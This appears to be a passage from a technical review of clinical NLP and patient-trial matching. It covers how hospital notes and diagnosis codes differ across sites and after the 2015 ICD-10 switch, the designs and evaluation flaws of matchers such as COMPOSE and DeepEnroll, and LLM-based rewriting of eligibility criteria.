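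*Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* (2018) reports that the program's F-score was 0.937 at Mayo and 0.813 at Sanford. Adjusting the program to Sanford's notes raised its score there to 0.908, which closed 77% of the gap. The program identified 92% of the children with asthma, and 89% of the children it identified had the disease. Local adjustment probably worked so well because the asthma criteria depended on concepts that the two hospitals shared.

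Two hospitals' records can be similar overall and still differ in the sentences that matter. Fu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the impact of EHR heterogeneity for clinical research*, compared 500 brain scan reports from the Mayo Clinic with 500 from Tufts Medical Center in Boston. They were looking for silent brain infarcts, areas of dead tissue in patients who have never had stroke symptoms, and for white matter disease, a common change in older brains. Word similarity was 0.82, higher than for the asthma notes, yet the two hospitals described the same findings very differently.

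| | Mayo Clinic | Tufts Medical Center |
|---|---|---|
| Format | No standard template | Template |
| Average length | 217 words and symbols | 368 words and symbols |
| No new infarct | "No restricted diffusion" | "No acute territorial infarct" |
| White matter disease | "Mild leukoaraiosis" | "White matter hypodensity", probably from "chronic microangiopathy" |

A program that learned to look for "leukoaraiosis" at Mayo would miss the typical Tufts description. A longer list of synonyms would solve that problem but would not recover details that the reports leave out. Among the reports that mentioned white matter disease, 20% at Tufts did not grade its severity, compared with 9% at Mayo.

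Hospitals also differ in whether they use standard scales. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* compared how three institutions recorded patients' ability to manage daily activities such as washing and dressing. Two relied heavily on scored questionnaires, though in different ways, and the third did not use them for this purpose. A program that looks for a score would work poorly at the third institution even if its staff described every patient's abilities carefully in prose.

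Some apparent differences between hospitals come from their software. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2026) cites an analysis of two Mayo Clinic sites that changed their EHR systems. The structure and meaning of notes varied considerably between the old and new systems. Notes also varied significantly between specialties, but only slightly between the two sites. This agrees with the epilepsy results, where a change of author reduced accuracy more than a change of hospital.

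### How a phrase becomes a shortcut

Specialists tend to write more precisely about their own subject. Xie and colleagues give the example of an epilepsy specialist who writes "focal impaired awareness seizure" where a doctor outside neurology writes only "a seizure". If most patients with a condition see a specialist and most patients without it do not, a model can learn to recognise the specialist's wording instead of the condition.

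For example, suppose half the patients at the home hospital have a condition, and specialist phrasing appears in 90% of notes on patients who have it and 10% of notes on those who don't. A feature's likelihood ratio is its frequency in patients with the condition divided by its frequency in patients without it. The phrasing has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so seeing it multiplies the odds of the condition by 9. The ratio for a note without the phrasing is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9.

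Now take a patient whose symptoms and test results favour the condition by 3 to 1, but whose note lacks the phrasing. If the phrasing and the clinical content are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, the model can multiply the ratios:

odds = prior odds × ratio for content × ratio for phrasing

| | Correct calculation at home | Correct calculation at a hospital where phrasing is unrelated to diagnosis |
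|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical content | 3 | 3 |
| No specialist phrasing | 1/9 | 1 |
| Final odds | 1/3 | 3 |
| Probability of the condition | 25% | 75% |

At the new hospital, the model still uses the home calculation, so it gives the patient a 25% probability and misses the condition, although the clinical content alone would have given the right answer. It can just as easily make the opposite error. If the content is 3 to 1 against the condition but the phrasing is present, the model calculates odds of 1/3 × 9 = 3 and wrongly reports the condition.

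The shortcut also makes the model look better in tests at its home hospital. Suppose the clinical content points to the right answer for 75% of patients, with the same 3-to-1 odds for each patient. The phrasing is stronger evidence, so the model always follows it and is right for 90% of patients at home. At the new hospital its accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. A model that used only the content would be right for 75% of patients at both hospitals. Developers who compared the two models only on home data would choose the one that does worse at the new hospital.

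This is a concept shift, even though the disease has not changed. Causal models of writing style formalize this idea by separating the author's influence on a note from the patient's.

Real notes contain thousands of overlapping features, so the effect is rarely this clear. The epilepsy results are consistent with a shortcut but don't prove the model used one, because the notes by non-specialists also contained less information. In 35% of notes from outside neurology, human reviewers could not tell whether the patient was free of seizures, compared with 8% of the epilepsy specialists' notes.

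### One stroke, two sets of codes

Codes, like notes, can differ between hospitals, even though hospitals in a country usually share the same code lists. US hospitals, for example, record diagnoses with a national version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing. But staff at each hospital decide which code fits, how specific to make it and whether to record a fact as a code at all.

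An invented patient could go to either of two hospitals. A clot has blocked the left middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of that side of the brain, and the patient scores 9 on the NIHSS, a stroke severity scale. Sixty days earlier, the patient had weakness that lasted an hour, and a scan showed a small infarct. The hospitals could plausibly code these facts as follows.

| Fact | Hospital A | Hospital B |
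|---|---|---|
| Today's stroke | I63.412, stroke from a clot that travelled to the left middle cerebral artery | I63.9, stroke, unspecified |
| Severity score of 9 | R29.709, NIHSS score 9 | No code; the score is in a neurologist's note |
| Episode 60 days ago | I63.9, stroke, unspecified | G45.9, transient ischaemic attack |

A transient ischaemic attack is a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that leaves no infarct. Hospital B's mistake is realistic, since Fu and colleagues note that doctors sometimes give this diagnosis when symptoms pass quickly even though a scan shows an infarct.

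Suppose a matcher that reads only these codes screens the patient for the stroke trial described earlier, which requires a severity score of at least 6 and no stroke in the past 90 days. At Hospital A, the matcher finds the score and the earlier stroke, and correctly excludes the patient. At Hospital B, it can't confirm the score and finds no code for the earlier stroke. If it got the score from the neurologist's note, it would wrongly find that the patient satisfied both rules.

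Cutting each code to its first three characters would remove only one of these differences. Both versions of today's stroke would become I63, but the earlier episode would still be I63 at one hospital and G45 at the other. If a third hospital had treated that episode, the record might contain only Z86.73, a history code that covers both strokes and transient attacks without giving their dates.

Some conditions are seldom coded at any hospital. Fu and colleagues had to search scan reports because no ICD code identified silent infarcts or white matter disease. Tamang and colleagues say that codes often omit facts such as daily functioning and social circumstances. In one comparison, codes for social needs identified only 1 of 48 affected patients. A model that treats a missing code as evidence that the patient is well will often be wrong, and more often at hospitals that code less.

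Payment can push coding in the other direction. In 2026, ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* described an analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a group of US health insurers. The analysis found a significant rise in maternity patients coded for acute anaemia after bleeding, a serious condition that usually requires a transfusion. Many of these patients received neither a transfusion nor other appropriate treatment, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*.

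The insurers suspect that AI scribes contribute to the rise, but they pay these claims, so they have an interest in disputing them. Hospitals may instead be recording mild anaemia that they used to leave out. In either case, the code now identifies a different group of patients, and the change was faster at some hospitals than at others.

### What happened when every US hospital changed codes at once

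On 1 October 2015, the US switched from the ninth revision of the ICD to the tenth. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,600 to 71,500. The number of hospital procedure codes rose from about 4,000 to 72,000, according to *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system*. Because the codes changed overnight while the patients stayed much the same, the switch is an unusually clear test of how much the way patients are recorded affects their data.

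*Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, with at least 18 million people in every month. In October 2015, 99.8% of diagnoses already used the new codes. The researchers counted the people with a diagnosis in each category of three grouping schemes, which combine thousands of codes into broader conditions. In two of the schemes, about one category in six rose or fell by at least 20% immediately after the switch. Some of the largest jumps were in a scheme that the US government uses to adjust payments to insurers.

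| Category | Immediate change |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | +131.5% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | +92.4% |
| Diabetes without complications | −19.1% |
| Unstable angina and similar conditions | −31.6% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | −54.5% |

Recorded heart attacks more than doubled overnight because the payment scheme had begun to count a common type that it previously placed in another category. A second scheme already included this type and showed no meaningful change. The diabetes figures changed because the new codes link complications directly to the disease. A patient with diabetes and low blood sugar might previously have had two unrelated codes, but a single new code describes both and counts as diabetes with a complication.

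Broad groups hide much of this disruption. In the third scheme, which has only 19 chapters, no category changed by 20% or more. But a chapter such as diseases of the circulatory system is of little use to a matcher that has to distinguish a stroke from other circulatory diseases.

Translating the old codes into the new ones only partly solves the problem, because just 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one equivalent. For example, the old code for a stroke caused by a travelling clot did not identify the artery, so translation cannot recover which artery was blocked. All the MIMIC-III records predate the change to the new codes.

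The disruption also affects trained models. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) used insurance claims from patients with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure and stroke. They translated all the old codes into new ones and kept only the first three characters of each. They trained a neural network on records up to the end of 2013 and tested it month by month. Its AUC declined gradually, then dropped rapidly between October and December 2015.

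Lee and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by giving more weight to older patients whose codes resembled those of newer patients. The gains were small. For predicting strokes a year ahead, one network's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.570 to 0.590, where guessing would score about 0.5. The older records still helped. On the same task, a network trained only on three months of new records had an AUC of 0.533, while one that also used the reweighted older records reached 0.609.

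Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, found a similar break at a single Boston hospital. To predict deaths in hospital, they trained models on each year's records from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on every year. Both the data and the models' scores fell into two groups, roughly before and after the switch to the new codes, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters.

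That seems to conflict with the stability of the 19 chapters in the insurance claims. One possible reason is that Fernández-Narro and colleagues also used procedure codes, whose old and new chapters were hard to match. The dataset also disguises admission dates, so the assigned year could be off by a year. Other changes at the hospital around 2015 may have contributed to the break.

### Are the patients different, or only their records?

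Differences between two hospitals are harder to interpret than the October 2015 change, which had the same population on both sides of it. Among patients aged 50 or over who had a CT scan, Fu and colleagues found silent infarcts in 12.5% of reports at Mayo and 7.4% at Tufts. They suggest that Mayo may receive more patients from far away, who could differ from the mostly local patients at Tufts. Radiologists at Tufts may also have left some infarcts out of their reports because they considered them unimportant. Interviews with the people who labelled the reports seemed to support this second explanation.

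If the true rate were 12.5% at both hospitals and omission were the only cause of the difference, Tufts radiologists would have left out about 41% of the infarcts. The figures for white matter disease make it less convincing that one hospital's patients were simply sicker. Tufts reported the disease almost twice as often as Mayo on CT scans (55.0% against 28.7%) but less often on MRI scans (51.7% against 69.2%). Patients at one hospital could not plausibly be both healthier and sicker in this respect, though the hospitals may have sent different patients for each type of scan.

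Specialists could find out whether Tufts reports omitted more by rereading scans from both hospitals without knowing the original reports. Fu and colleagues asked four neuroradiologists to reread 81 scans from each hospital, after removing details that identified the source. Agreement with the reports was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but this figure averages the two hospitals, so it can't be used to compare them.

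How a hospital should adjust a model depends on why Tufts reports mention fewer silent infarcts. If Tufts patients have fewer of them, the hospital should lower the model's estimate of how common they are. If radiologists leave infarcts out of their reports, the same correction would improve the model's score on a test that treats the reports as correct, but the model would still miss affected patients.

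Treatment also differs between hospitals. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* cites research in which rates of surgical procedures varied four- to eightfold across 306 US regions. Classic work in Vermont found that differences in patients' needs could not explain such variation. A model may learn that patients who have an operation are severely ill, which could be true where surgeons operate rarely but false where they operate often. The record of the operation is accurate in both places, so standardising the codes would not help.

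Sanchez and colleagues distinguish population shift, where the patients differ, from acquisition shift, where the collection method differs, and annotation shift, where the people who label the data differ. They recommend working out how the data arose before choosing a remedy. In patient records, the main kinds of shift need different remedies.

| What differs | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
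| Wording | "Leukoaraiosis" or "chronic microangiopathy" | Add local terms, or train on text in the local style |
| Codes | The same brief stroke under I63 or G45 | Translate codes where possible and check the notes |
| Missing facts | Paper records, or infarcts left out of reports | Find another source, or answer "unknown" |
| Patients | More referrals from far away | Reweight the training data or adjust expected frequencies |
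| Treatment | More surgery for the same illness | Stop using the treatment as a sign of severity |

Synthetic text is best suited to addressing differences in wording, because a language model can restate the same facts in another hospital's style. The model cannot recover facts that staff never recorded, and the restyled notes would still describe the original hospital's mix of patients and treatments.

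## Why does a matcher fail on criteria it has not seen?

Trials differ in their wording much as hospitals differ in their notes. Each trial team writes its own eligibility criteria and may revise them after recruitment begins, so a matcher can face new wording even in a trial it has already screened for. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) collects 11,913 examples of revised criteria from the amendment documents of 5,735 trials. Trained matchers are poorly prepared for new wording because most have learned from few distinct criteria, or from labels that don't depend on whether the patient meets the criterion.

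### What makes criteria hard to apply

A criterion is often a single sentence, but applying it can take several steps. The criteria below come from trials that Gao and colleagues used for COMPOSE, from *DeepEnroll* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) and from *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano and colleagues, 2024).

| Feature | Wording | What the matcher has to establish |
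|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Heart failure with ejection fraction ≤ 40" | The share of blood the heart pumps out per beat, as well as the diagnosis |
| Unstated threshold | "Serum creatinine > upper limit of normal" | The normal range for this blood test |
| Time window | "MI in the past 6 months" | The date of the heart attack (MI), counted back from screening |
| Exception | "Taken a dietary supplement (excluding vitamin D) in the past 2 months" | Which products count as supplements |
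| Vague term | "Clinically significant psychiatric diseases" | How severe an illness has to be |
| General name | "active, known or suspected autoimmune disease" | Which of many specific codes belong to the group |

A single word in a criterion can change which test result matters. One criterion accepts "any" HbA1c value (a measure of average blood sugar) between 6.5% and 9.5%. A patient whose latest result is 10.2% qualifies if an earlier one was 8%, but would fail if the criterion said "current". In a study by Wornow and colleagues, clinicians who reviewed GPT-4's explanations found that it often used outdated test results when several notes gave different values.

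Some criteria contain a small calculation. In the same set, "advanced" heart disease means having at least two of four features: taking two or more drugs for it (a), a past heart attack (b), current angina (c), and past or present ischaemia, which is a shortage of blood to the heart (d). If each letter is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the patient meets the criterion when

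a + b + c + d ≥ 2

A patient on three heart drugs with none of the other features scores 1 and fails. A patient on one drug who has had a heart attack also seems to score 1. But ischaemia damages the heart in most heart attacks, so a literal reader could count the same event under both b and d and accept the patient.

Negation depends on both a criterion's wording and the list it appears in. "Pregnant" in the exclusion list and "not pregnant" in the inclusion list express the same rule but need opposite labels. An exception adds another reversal. If the supplement rule in the table were an exclusion criterion, a patient who took only vitamin D would still be eligible.

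Cancer trials often require "adequate organ function", which some protocols define with laboratory limits and others leave to the doctor's judgment. *SatIR* (2026) translates criteria into logical constraints, but still uses a language model on the original text for the final decision because nuanced clinical judgments are hard to formalise completely.

A matcher can misapply a criterion that uses a general disease name, even when the patient's record is complete. One trial of a drug for nerve damage caused by diabetes lists "Clinically significant neurological diseases" among its criteria. Nerve damage from diabetes is itself a neurological disease, so a matcher that excluded patients with any neurological code would reject all the patients the trial was meant for. The reader has to infer that the criterion means other neurological diseases.

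### How COMPOSE compares a patient with a criterion

COMPOSE is the standard example of a trained matcher, and Yuan and colleagues later used nearly the same design. It works in four steps.

It first converts the criterion into a vector. Clinical BERT, an encoder model trained on medical text, gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Filters then slide along the sentence, covering 1, 3, 5 or 7 words at a time, and respond to particular patterns. A "highway" layer blends these patterns with a further filtered version of them:

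v = u × Conv(x) + (1 − u) × x

Here x is the output of the first filters, Conv(x) is the result of filtering x again, and u is a learned weight between 0 and 1. Finally, COMPOSE keeps only the highest value of each feature across the sentence. This gives every criterion a vector of the same length but discards the position of each feature. If a criterion mentions two events with different time windows, the vector may not show which window belongs to which event unless an earlier layer linked them.

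The second step summarises the patient's record. COMPOSE replaces each code with its description, such as "Contact dermatitis and other eczema", so that record and criterion are both in words. It stores diagnoses, drugs and procedures separately, each at four levels of a medical classification, from the broadest category to the most specific. This makes 12 memory slots, and COMPOSE updates them at each visit:

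m ← m × (1 − erase) + add

The network calculates "erase" and "add" values from the visit's codes. An erase value near 1 clears the old content of a slot, and a value near 0 keeps it. The broader levels let a specific code match a general disease name.

In the third step, the criterion determines which slots count. COMPOSE transforms the criterion's vector into a query, q, and compares it with every slot. It then turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1:

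weight of slot k = exp(mₖ · q) ÷ Σⱼ exp(mⱼ · q)

With only three slots, scored 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted sum of the slots is the part of the record that COMPOSE uses for this criterion. For a criterion about "warfarin or other coumarin derivatives", the attention went to both a specific and a broader level of the drug memory, because warfarin is a single drug and coumarin derivatives are a family.

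The last step combines this sum with the criterion and the patient's age and gender to predict "match", "mismatch" or "unknown". During training, COMPOSE minimises the ordinary classification error plus a second penalty. This depends on s, the cosine similarity between the criterion and the selected part of the record:

penalty for an inclusion criterion = 1 − s

penalty for an exclusion criterion = max(0, s − 0.3)

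An inclusion criterion with a similarity of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.1. An exclusion criterion with a similarity of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.2, and one at 0.3 or below adds none. Training therefore makes patients more similar to their trial's inclusion criteria and less similar to its exclusion criteria. Removing this penalty lowered trial-level accuracy from 83.7% to 82.1%. Replacing the patient memory with a simpler network lowered it to 78.3%.

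COMPOSE's prediction formula has no input for whether a criterion came from the inclusion or exclusion list, so the model has to infer this from the wording. It could predict incorrectly when a new trial puts a familiar criterion in the other list.

COMPOSE also lacks the information to apply many criteria. It receives visits in order, as lists of codes, without test results or the time between visits, so it can't check whether an ejection fraction is below 40% or whether a heart attack happened within six months.

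DeepEnroll, the earlier network by Zhang and colleagues, treats matching as entailment, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It has a separate module for numbers, which converts "more than 20 mg" into a range from 20 to infinity, a unit and the drug concerned, then compares the range with a value in the record if the units are compatible. Removing the module lowered F1 only from 0.754 to 0.739. One likely reason for the small drop is that the patient data were insurance claims, which seldom include test results.

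DeepEnroll did particularly badly on BLITZ, a heart failure study, matching fewer than 30% of patients correctly. Zhang and colleagues blame ambiguous abbreviations in the criteria and one criterion unrelated to anything in the records.

### What enrolment labels leave out

COMPOSE labelled 94.5% of patient-criterion pairs correctly, with an AUC of 98.0%, even though it could not check many of the criteria. This was possible because Gao and colleagues based the labels on which trials each patient had joined, with no separate judgment on each criterion. They labelled every inclusion criterion of a patient's own trial "match", every exclusion criterion of that trial "mismatch", and criteria from other trials "unknown".

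The correct label thus depends only on whether the criterion belongs to a trial the patient joined and whether it is in the inclusion or exclusion list. A network can learn that stroke criteria go with stroke patients, and that certain phrases are typical of exclusions, without learning to check whether a patient meets a criterion. This shortcut works well on familiar trials but is much less useful for a new stroke trial, where all the candidates are stroke patients and the task is to find which ones are eligible.

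The training data contained no patient whom a trial had considered and rejected. Enrolment records omit these patients, but records of screening decisions would include them. Suppose a trial requires a stroke severity score of at least 6 and staff turn away a patient who scored 5. Comparing that patient with an enrolled patient who scored 6 would help a network learn what the threshold means.

Enrolment data also omit eligible patients who declined to join a trial, so they look the same as patients whom nobody considered. In Unger's pooled studies, nearly half of the patients offered a cancer trial declined.

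The trial-level test has a related flaw. Gao and colleagues tested each patient only against trials the patient had joined, so the right answer was always "eligible". A program that accepted everyone would have scored 100%. COMPOSE's 83.7% therefore measures recall and does not show how many ineligible patients it would accept. *TREEMENT* (2023), a later network, reached 84.9% on the same kind of test.

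Like Gao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues held out patients (20% of them) but no trials. COMPOSE's scores for small groups of trials give some indication of how it might do on a new trial.

| Trials | COMPOSE | DeepEnroll | Criteria2Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 590 | 83.7% | 67.4% | 61.5% |
| Chronic diseases (19 trials) | 59.3% | 33.5% | 51.0% |
| Cancer (33 trials) | 63.7% | 0% | 27.2% |
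| Rare diseases (5 trials) | 68.8% | 0% | 22.9% |

The average trial in the dataset had 169 patients, but the cancer trials had only about 120 in total, and half of those were in one trial. Several cancer trials had a single patient. If that patient was in the test set, the network could not learn from any enrolled patient in that trial. DeepEnroll got every cancer patient wrong, and COMPOSE's accuracy on them was 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy.

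Having few examples only partly explains the failure. Criteria2Query, which converts criteria into database queries and needs no training on these patients, also did much worse on cancer. This suggests that cancer criteria are inherently harder to apply. Gao and colleagues note that cancer criteria are stricter and require more specific diagnoses and drugs. For the chronic diseases, they blame vague wording such as chronic pain "of any type".

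### Many pairs, few sentences

A matcher can train on many labelled pairs that contain few distinct criteria. Yuan and colleagues had 100,000 pairs, but these came from 825 patients and only 150 criterion sentences in six stroke trials, so each sentence appeared in about 667 pairs on average. Adding 10,000 patients would create many more pairs and teach the network more about patients, but it would still have only 150 sentences from which to learn how people write criteria.

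Suppose the only severity rule in the training data is "NIHSS score ≥ 6". Because the number is 6 in every pair that contains the rule, the network can fit the data without learning what the number means. It can treat the whole rule as a label for a certain kind of patient. If a new trial requires a score of at least 10, the network may still accept patients who score 7. To learn the number's role, it needs training examples with several thresholds and patients on both sides of each.

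Even 150 overstates the variety, because sentences from one trial share an author and a disease. The number of trials matters more for judging how well a matcher handles new ones. COMPOSE had a much broader set of 590 trials, with an average of about 17 criteria each. That should make it better prepared for new wording than a network trained on six trials, but the published test cannot confirm this.

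The problem is most severe in Siamese-PTM, which Chowdhury, Rajaganapathy and colleagues (2024) describe in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials using LLaMA 2 Embeddings*. Their network passes the patient's record and the trial's criteria through two encoders with shared weights, then combines the resulting vectors to predict eligibility. They argue that pairing the inputs increases the number of training samples, so the network can "generalize well on new patient-criteria inputs".

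The data came from 180 Mayo Clinic patients and five trials on cognitive disorders. Siamese-PTM takes all of a trial's criteria as one input, so it had only five criteria texts to learn from. Chowdhury and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every fifth has been tested. They do not report a test on a trial left out of training, so the best F1 of 0.92 is evidence about new patients, and the claim about new criteria remains untested. They also say that the narrow range of conditions and the single institution limit how far the results apply.

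These labels were better than COMPOSE's in one respect, because 130 of the 180 patients did not qualify. The researchers identified them by running database queries based on each trial's criteria. But a query can test only what its author could express in code, so a network trained on the results can inherit the query's mistakes and omissions. If the query omits a vague criterion, nothing in the labels trains the network to apply it.

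### How errors add up over a whole trial

If a matcher's accuracy on each criterion is p and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all n criteria right is pⁿ. With 20 criteria, that chance is 36% at 95% accuracy and 12% at 90%.

Under the strict rule, errors mainly harm eligible patients. One error is enough to reject an eligible patient, so a matcher that judges each of 20 criteria with 95% accuracy would find only 36% of them. An ineligible patient who fails one criterion gets through only if the matcher misses that failure and judges the other 19 criteria correctly. The chance is at most 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 2%.

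In *TrialMatchAI* (2025), experts reviewed 950 patient-criterion pairs from synthetic patients and found that the system recognised 89.7% of violated exclusion criteria and 96.9% of those that were not violated. If errors were independent, the system would have a 73% chance of passing a patient who violated none of 10 exclusion criteria, and a 53% chance if there were 20.

Real errors are rarely independent, so fewer verdicts can contain an error than independence would predict. Suppose the matcher judges every criterion wrongly for 5% of patients, perhaps because most of their notes are missing, and every criterion correctly for everyone else. Accuracy per criterion is still 95%, but 95% of verdicts now contain no error.

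COMPOSE's errors were clustered in this way. Gao and colleagues repeated the trial-level test with looser rules, counting a patient as matched if COMPOSE labeled at least 90%, 80% or 70% of the criteria correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.2%, 91.9% and 93.3%. COMPOSE therefore got more than 30% of the criteria wrong for 6.7% of patients. If errors were independent, with 17 criteria per trial and 94.5% accuracy per criterion, this would happen to about 1 patient in 5,000. Trials with very few criteria explain some of the difference, since one error is enough to fail a patient in a trial with three criteria, but probably not all of it.

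The lung cancer trial described earlier shows how such clusters arise. For one patient, COMPOSE returned "unknown" for five of the trial's seven criteria. Three of the five required facts that were missing from the claims data, and the other two named large groups of diseases.

Correlated errors can also make the result worse. If a matcher misreads the same one of 20 criteria for every patient, its accuracy per criterion is again 95%, but it makes an error on every patient. Unfamiliar wording is likely to cause this kind of failure, because the wording is the same for every patient. The 36% estimate could therefore be too high for a new trial.

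*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, which has this weakness by design. VERDICT uses a language model to translate a trial's criteria into logical formulas, and a solver then derives the verdict from them. Because the solver applies the formulas consistently, a mistranslated criterion would affect every patient it applied to. But staff can also inspect the formula and correct it once for all patients.

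Another response is to relax the rule that a patient must match every criterion. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) reports that this rule often excludes patients who may still be eligible in practice. It cites a study in which giving more weight to important criteria produced better trial-level results. However, someone has to choose the weights, and a low weight on a safety criterion could match a patient to a trial that would harm them.

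### What happens when someone rewords a criterion

In the clearest test in patient matching, Wornow and colleagues gave prompted models the original definitions of 13 criteria from a public competition, then more specific versions. GPT-4's recall rose from 0.74 to 0.92, while its precision barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.91. GPT-3.5's recall rose from 0.48 to 0.82, with precision steady at 0.76. The notes and models were the same, so the gain came from the definitions.

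But the researchers wrote the new definitions after looking at labelled training patients who did and did not meet each criterion. Under the new supplement rule, the model always had to count multivitamins and calcium carbonate. The original abdominal criterion listed bowel obstruction as an alternative to surgery, whereas the new one listed it as a type of surgery. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling the model how the human experts had interpreted the criteria, not only from clearer wording. Those experts had agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54), which suggests that the original wording was unclear to people too.

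A more detailed definition can also introduce errors. One criterion required patients to make their own medical decisions, and the new definition included an instruction to assume that they did unless the notes indicated otherwise. GPT-4 then accepted all 86 test patients, including the three who did not meet the criterion. Its accuracy on this criterion was still 96.5%.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old, and current models may need less help. Criterion length still seems to matter for somewhat newer models. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a small Mistral model with human reviewers on 341 patient-trial pairs. Disagreement was more frequent on longer criteria. The study did not shorten any criteria to see whether the verdicts changed, and long criteria may simply contain more difficult rules.

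A more recent paper, *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), did change the wording of criteria, but it tested language models on deciding which papers belong in a literature review. For one criterion, the researchers spelled out acronyms and turned an inclusion rule into an exclusion rule. Agreement between models rose from 0.138 to 0.750 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell which one raised agreement, and models that agree can still all be wrong. When they split another criterion with several conditions into two, the models agreed perfectly on the part about whether the paper was in English.

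Trained networks can change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites a test of entailment, the task DeepEnroll is based on, in which paraphrasing changed 15–17% of the predictions of two older kinds of model. Transformers, the family that includes BERT, were more stable but still changed some answers. If a similar share of verdicts on criteria changed, it would be a serious problem for a trial with 20 criteria.

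Recent tests of trial matchers have mostly changed the patient and kept the criteria fixed. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 edited the profiles of suitable patients to make them clearly unsuitable for one reason. This tests whether the matcher detects a change in the patient's facts. To test how it responds to wording, the patient must stay fixed while each criterion is rewritten twice, once as a paraphrase that should leave the verdict unchanged and once as an altered rule that should reverse it. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), a competition on interpreting clinical trial reports, used both kinds of rewriting, including changes to numbers and units. Its organisers reviewed the rewrites manually and discarded poor ones, which is necessary because an intended paraphrase can accidentally change the rule.

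## Does rewriting criteria with a language model help on unseen trials?

A matcher trained on only 150 criterion sentences can depend on their exact wording. Training it on several wordings of each criterion might reduce this dependence. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the alternatives in a method they called LLM-PTM (LLM-based patient-trial matching). Their study is the main evidence that augmentation helps a matcher on trials outside its training data. Scores on such trials rose considerably, but it is unclear whether unfamiliar wording had caused the low scores without augmentation.

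### How LLM-PTM works

The 825 patients came from one Texas stroke database, and each had joined at least one of the six stroke trials that supplied the sentences. Their data were insurance claims listing diagnoses, drugs and procedures.

For each criterion c, Yuan and colleagues joined a fixed prompt, o, to the sentence and gave both to ChatGPT:

A(c) = ChatGPT(o + c)

ChatGPT rewrote each criterion c using a prompt that required different vocabulary and syntax but "identical semantic meaning". For example, it turned "Clinical diagnosis of ischemic stroke involving cerebral cortex" into a sentence about a clinical examination that had confirmed such a stroke. The rewritten versions of c form the set A(c), and the augmented data combine these sets for all the criteria. A network modelled on COMPOSE was then trained on the augmented data.

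Eligibility criteria are public, so a hospital could have an outside service rewrite them without sending it any patient records. In *LLM for Patient-Trial Matching*, an earlier version of the paper, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2023) described giving ChatGPT only the prompt and the criterion. In the later version, they say they also used "desensitized" patient data, although the formula is the same. They do not explain what the patient data contributed, so it is uncertain how far their procedure kept this privacy advantage.

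The size of the training set is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues report about 100,000 labelled pairs. The average trial had 25 criteria, so if each patient joined one trial, the original criteria would produce about 20,600 "match" and "mismatch" pairs. Adding two "unknown" pairs for each of these, as in COMPOSE, would bring the total to about 62,000. The rest may be pairs that use rewritten criteria, but Yuan and colleagues do not report how many rewrites they made per criterion.

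Rewriting criteria should help most when two trials word the same rule differently. One of the six trials, *Multi-arm Optimization of Stroke Thrombolysis (MOST)*, requires "Age ≥ 18", while another requires "Male or female subjects ≥ 18 years of age". In *Towards Fair Patient-Trial Matching via Patient-Criterion Level Fairness Constraint*, Chang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested a similar network on the same trials and patients. The network wrongly rejected a woman over 18 on the longer version of the rule, and they suspect that it gave too much weight to the word "Male". Training on several versions of the sentence could make the network rely less on that word.

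However, rewriting does not create new rules. Every faithful rewrite of "NIHSS score ≥ 6" still has a threshold of 6, so it doesn't train the network for a trial with a threshold of 10. Rewriting also can't supply missing facts about patients. At least 12 of the 33 criteria in MOST, such as "Platelets <100,000/mm3", depend on a blood test, a blood pressure reading or a time in minutes or hours, and insurance claims rarely contain these.

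### Results on familiar trials

Yuan and colleagues compared ChatGPT with three older ways of altering text. Word swapping exchanges words at random. Contextual insertion uses BERT to choose a word that fits the sentence and adds it at a random point. Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back into English. The study used Google Translate for this, with German, French and Spanish.

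| Augmentation | Criterion-level F1 | Trial-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.850 | 0.731 |
| Word swapping | 0.833 | 0.732 |
| Contextual insertion | 0.844 | 0.770 |
| Back-translation | 0.880 | 0.787 |
| ChatGPT rewriting (LLM-PTM) | 0.910 | 0.815 |

Back-translation with a free translation tool achieved half of ChatGPT's gain at the criterion level (0.030 versus 0.060) and two thirds of it at the trial level (0.056 versus 0.084).

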